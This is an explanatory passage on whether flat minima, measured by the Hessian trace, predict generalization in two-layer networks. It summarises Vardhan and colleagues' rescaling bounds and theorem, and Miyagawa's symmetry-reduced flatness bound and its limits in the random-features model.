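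*Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) compares solutions on a fixed training set. The labels follow a multi-index model, so they depend on only a few directions in input space. The student is a two-layer network with at least as many hidden units as training examples, so many weight settings fit the data exactly. A solution counts as flatter if its Hessian has a smaller trace.

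Rescaling can change the trace of any such network, but it cannot lower it below a certain limit. A ReLU unit with D inputs, incoming weights of length 1 and an outgoing weight a contributes about (1 + a²D)/2 to the trace. Multiplying its incoming weights by t and dividing its outgoing weight by t changes this to (t² + a²D/t²)/2, which is never smaller than |a|√D. The lowest trace rescaling can achieve is therefore √D times the sum of the absolute outgoing weights.

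Vardhan and colleagues used this limit to study a class of solutions that fit the training data but generalise badly, because their hidden units point away from the relevant directions. Such units need large outgoing weights to fit the labels. With ReLUs and P training examples, even the flattest rescaled version of such a solution has a trace at least √P times the minimum for any solution, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10,000 examples, that is a factor of roughly 100.

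They then proved that every solution whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum has a test loss close to the best possible. The theorem requires that the network can approximate the target rule very closely and that the label noise is very small, shrinking faster than 1/P as the training set grows. With more noise, even a good network needs large outgoing weights to fit the random part of the labels, and the difference in flatness disappears.

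The theorem covers only the flattest solutions. It does not imply that the flatter of two ordinary solutions generalises better, and no algorithm is guaranteed to find the flattest ones in this setting.

In experiments with 100 inputs, 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units, Vardhan and colleagues fixed the incoming weights at different degrees of alignment with the relevant directions, then solved for the outgoing weights that gave the flattest fit. When the target was a sum of five one-directional functions, flatter solutions had lower test losses for every activation function they tried. When the target was a single ReLU function and the network also used ReLUs, flatness was a poor guide to test loss, because some badly aligned networks could fit the data with small outgoing weights. Flatness also failed to predict test loss for a target that a two-layer network cannot approximate well.

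### Flatness after removing symmetries

Flatness is again measured by the trace of the Hessian, on the reduced space that Miyagawa uses to remove symmetries. For a squared loss and a solution that fits the data exactly, this trace equals the squared gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, averaged over the training inputs.

Miyagawa begins by arguing that if small deviations from a solution do not grow on average after one SGD step, the trace is at most twice the batch size divided by the learning rate. With batches of 5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 100. Solutions must therefore be flatter to remain stable under a larger learning rate or smaller batches. Huang and Deng also say that SGD usually favours flat regions, but note that it can favour sharp ones if the label noise is stronger in some directions than in others.

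A small trace limits how quickly the output changes around the training inputs. Miyagawa uses this to bound the average squared test error:

test error ≤ 2νs²(C × F + L²) + 4K²δ.

F is the trace on the reduced space, and s is the radius of a neighbourhood around each training input. A fraction δ of new inputs falls outside all the neighbourhoods, and ν measures how unevenly the rest are spread among them. L limits how steeply the target function can change, K limits the size of the outputs, and C depends on the first layer and the training inputs. The bound also requires the network to be linear within each neighbourhood.

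A flatter solution has a smaller F, which makes the bound smaller. But the bound is only an upper limit, so a sharp solution may also generalise well. Even if F were zero, the bound would still include the terms with L and δ.

Miyagawa tested the bound on small ReLU networks with four inputs and 25 training points, drawing all the test points from within 0.15 of a training point. All 28 networks that fitted the data stayed below the bound. But in the random-features model, with 201 Gaussian inputs and 603 training patterns, a new input is typically about 17 units from the nearest training input, which is further than it is from the origin (about 14). Neighbourhoods large enough to cover most new inputs would make s² about 300, so this bound cannot explain why flat solutions generalise better in this model.
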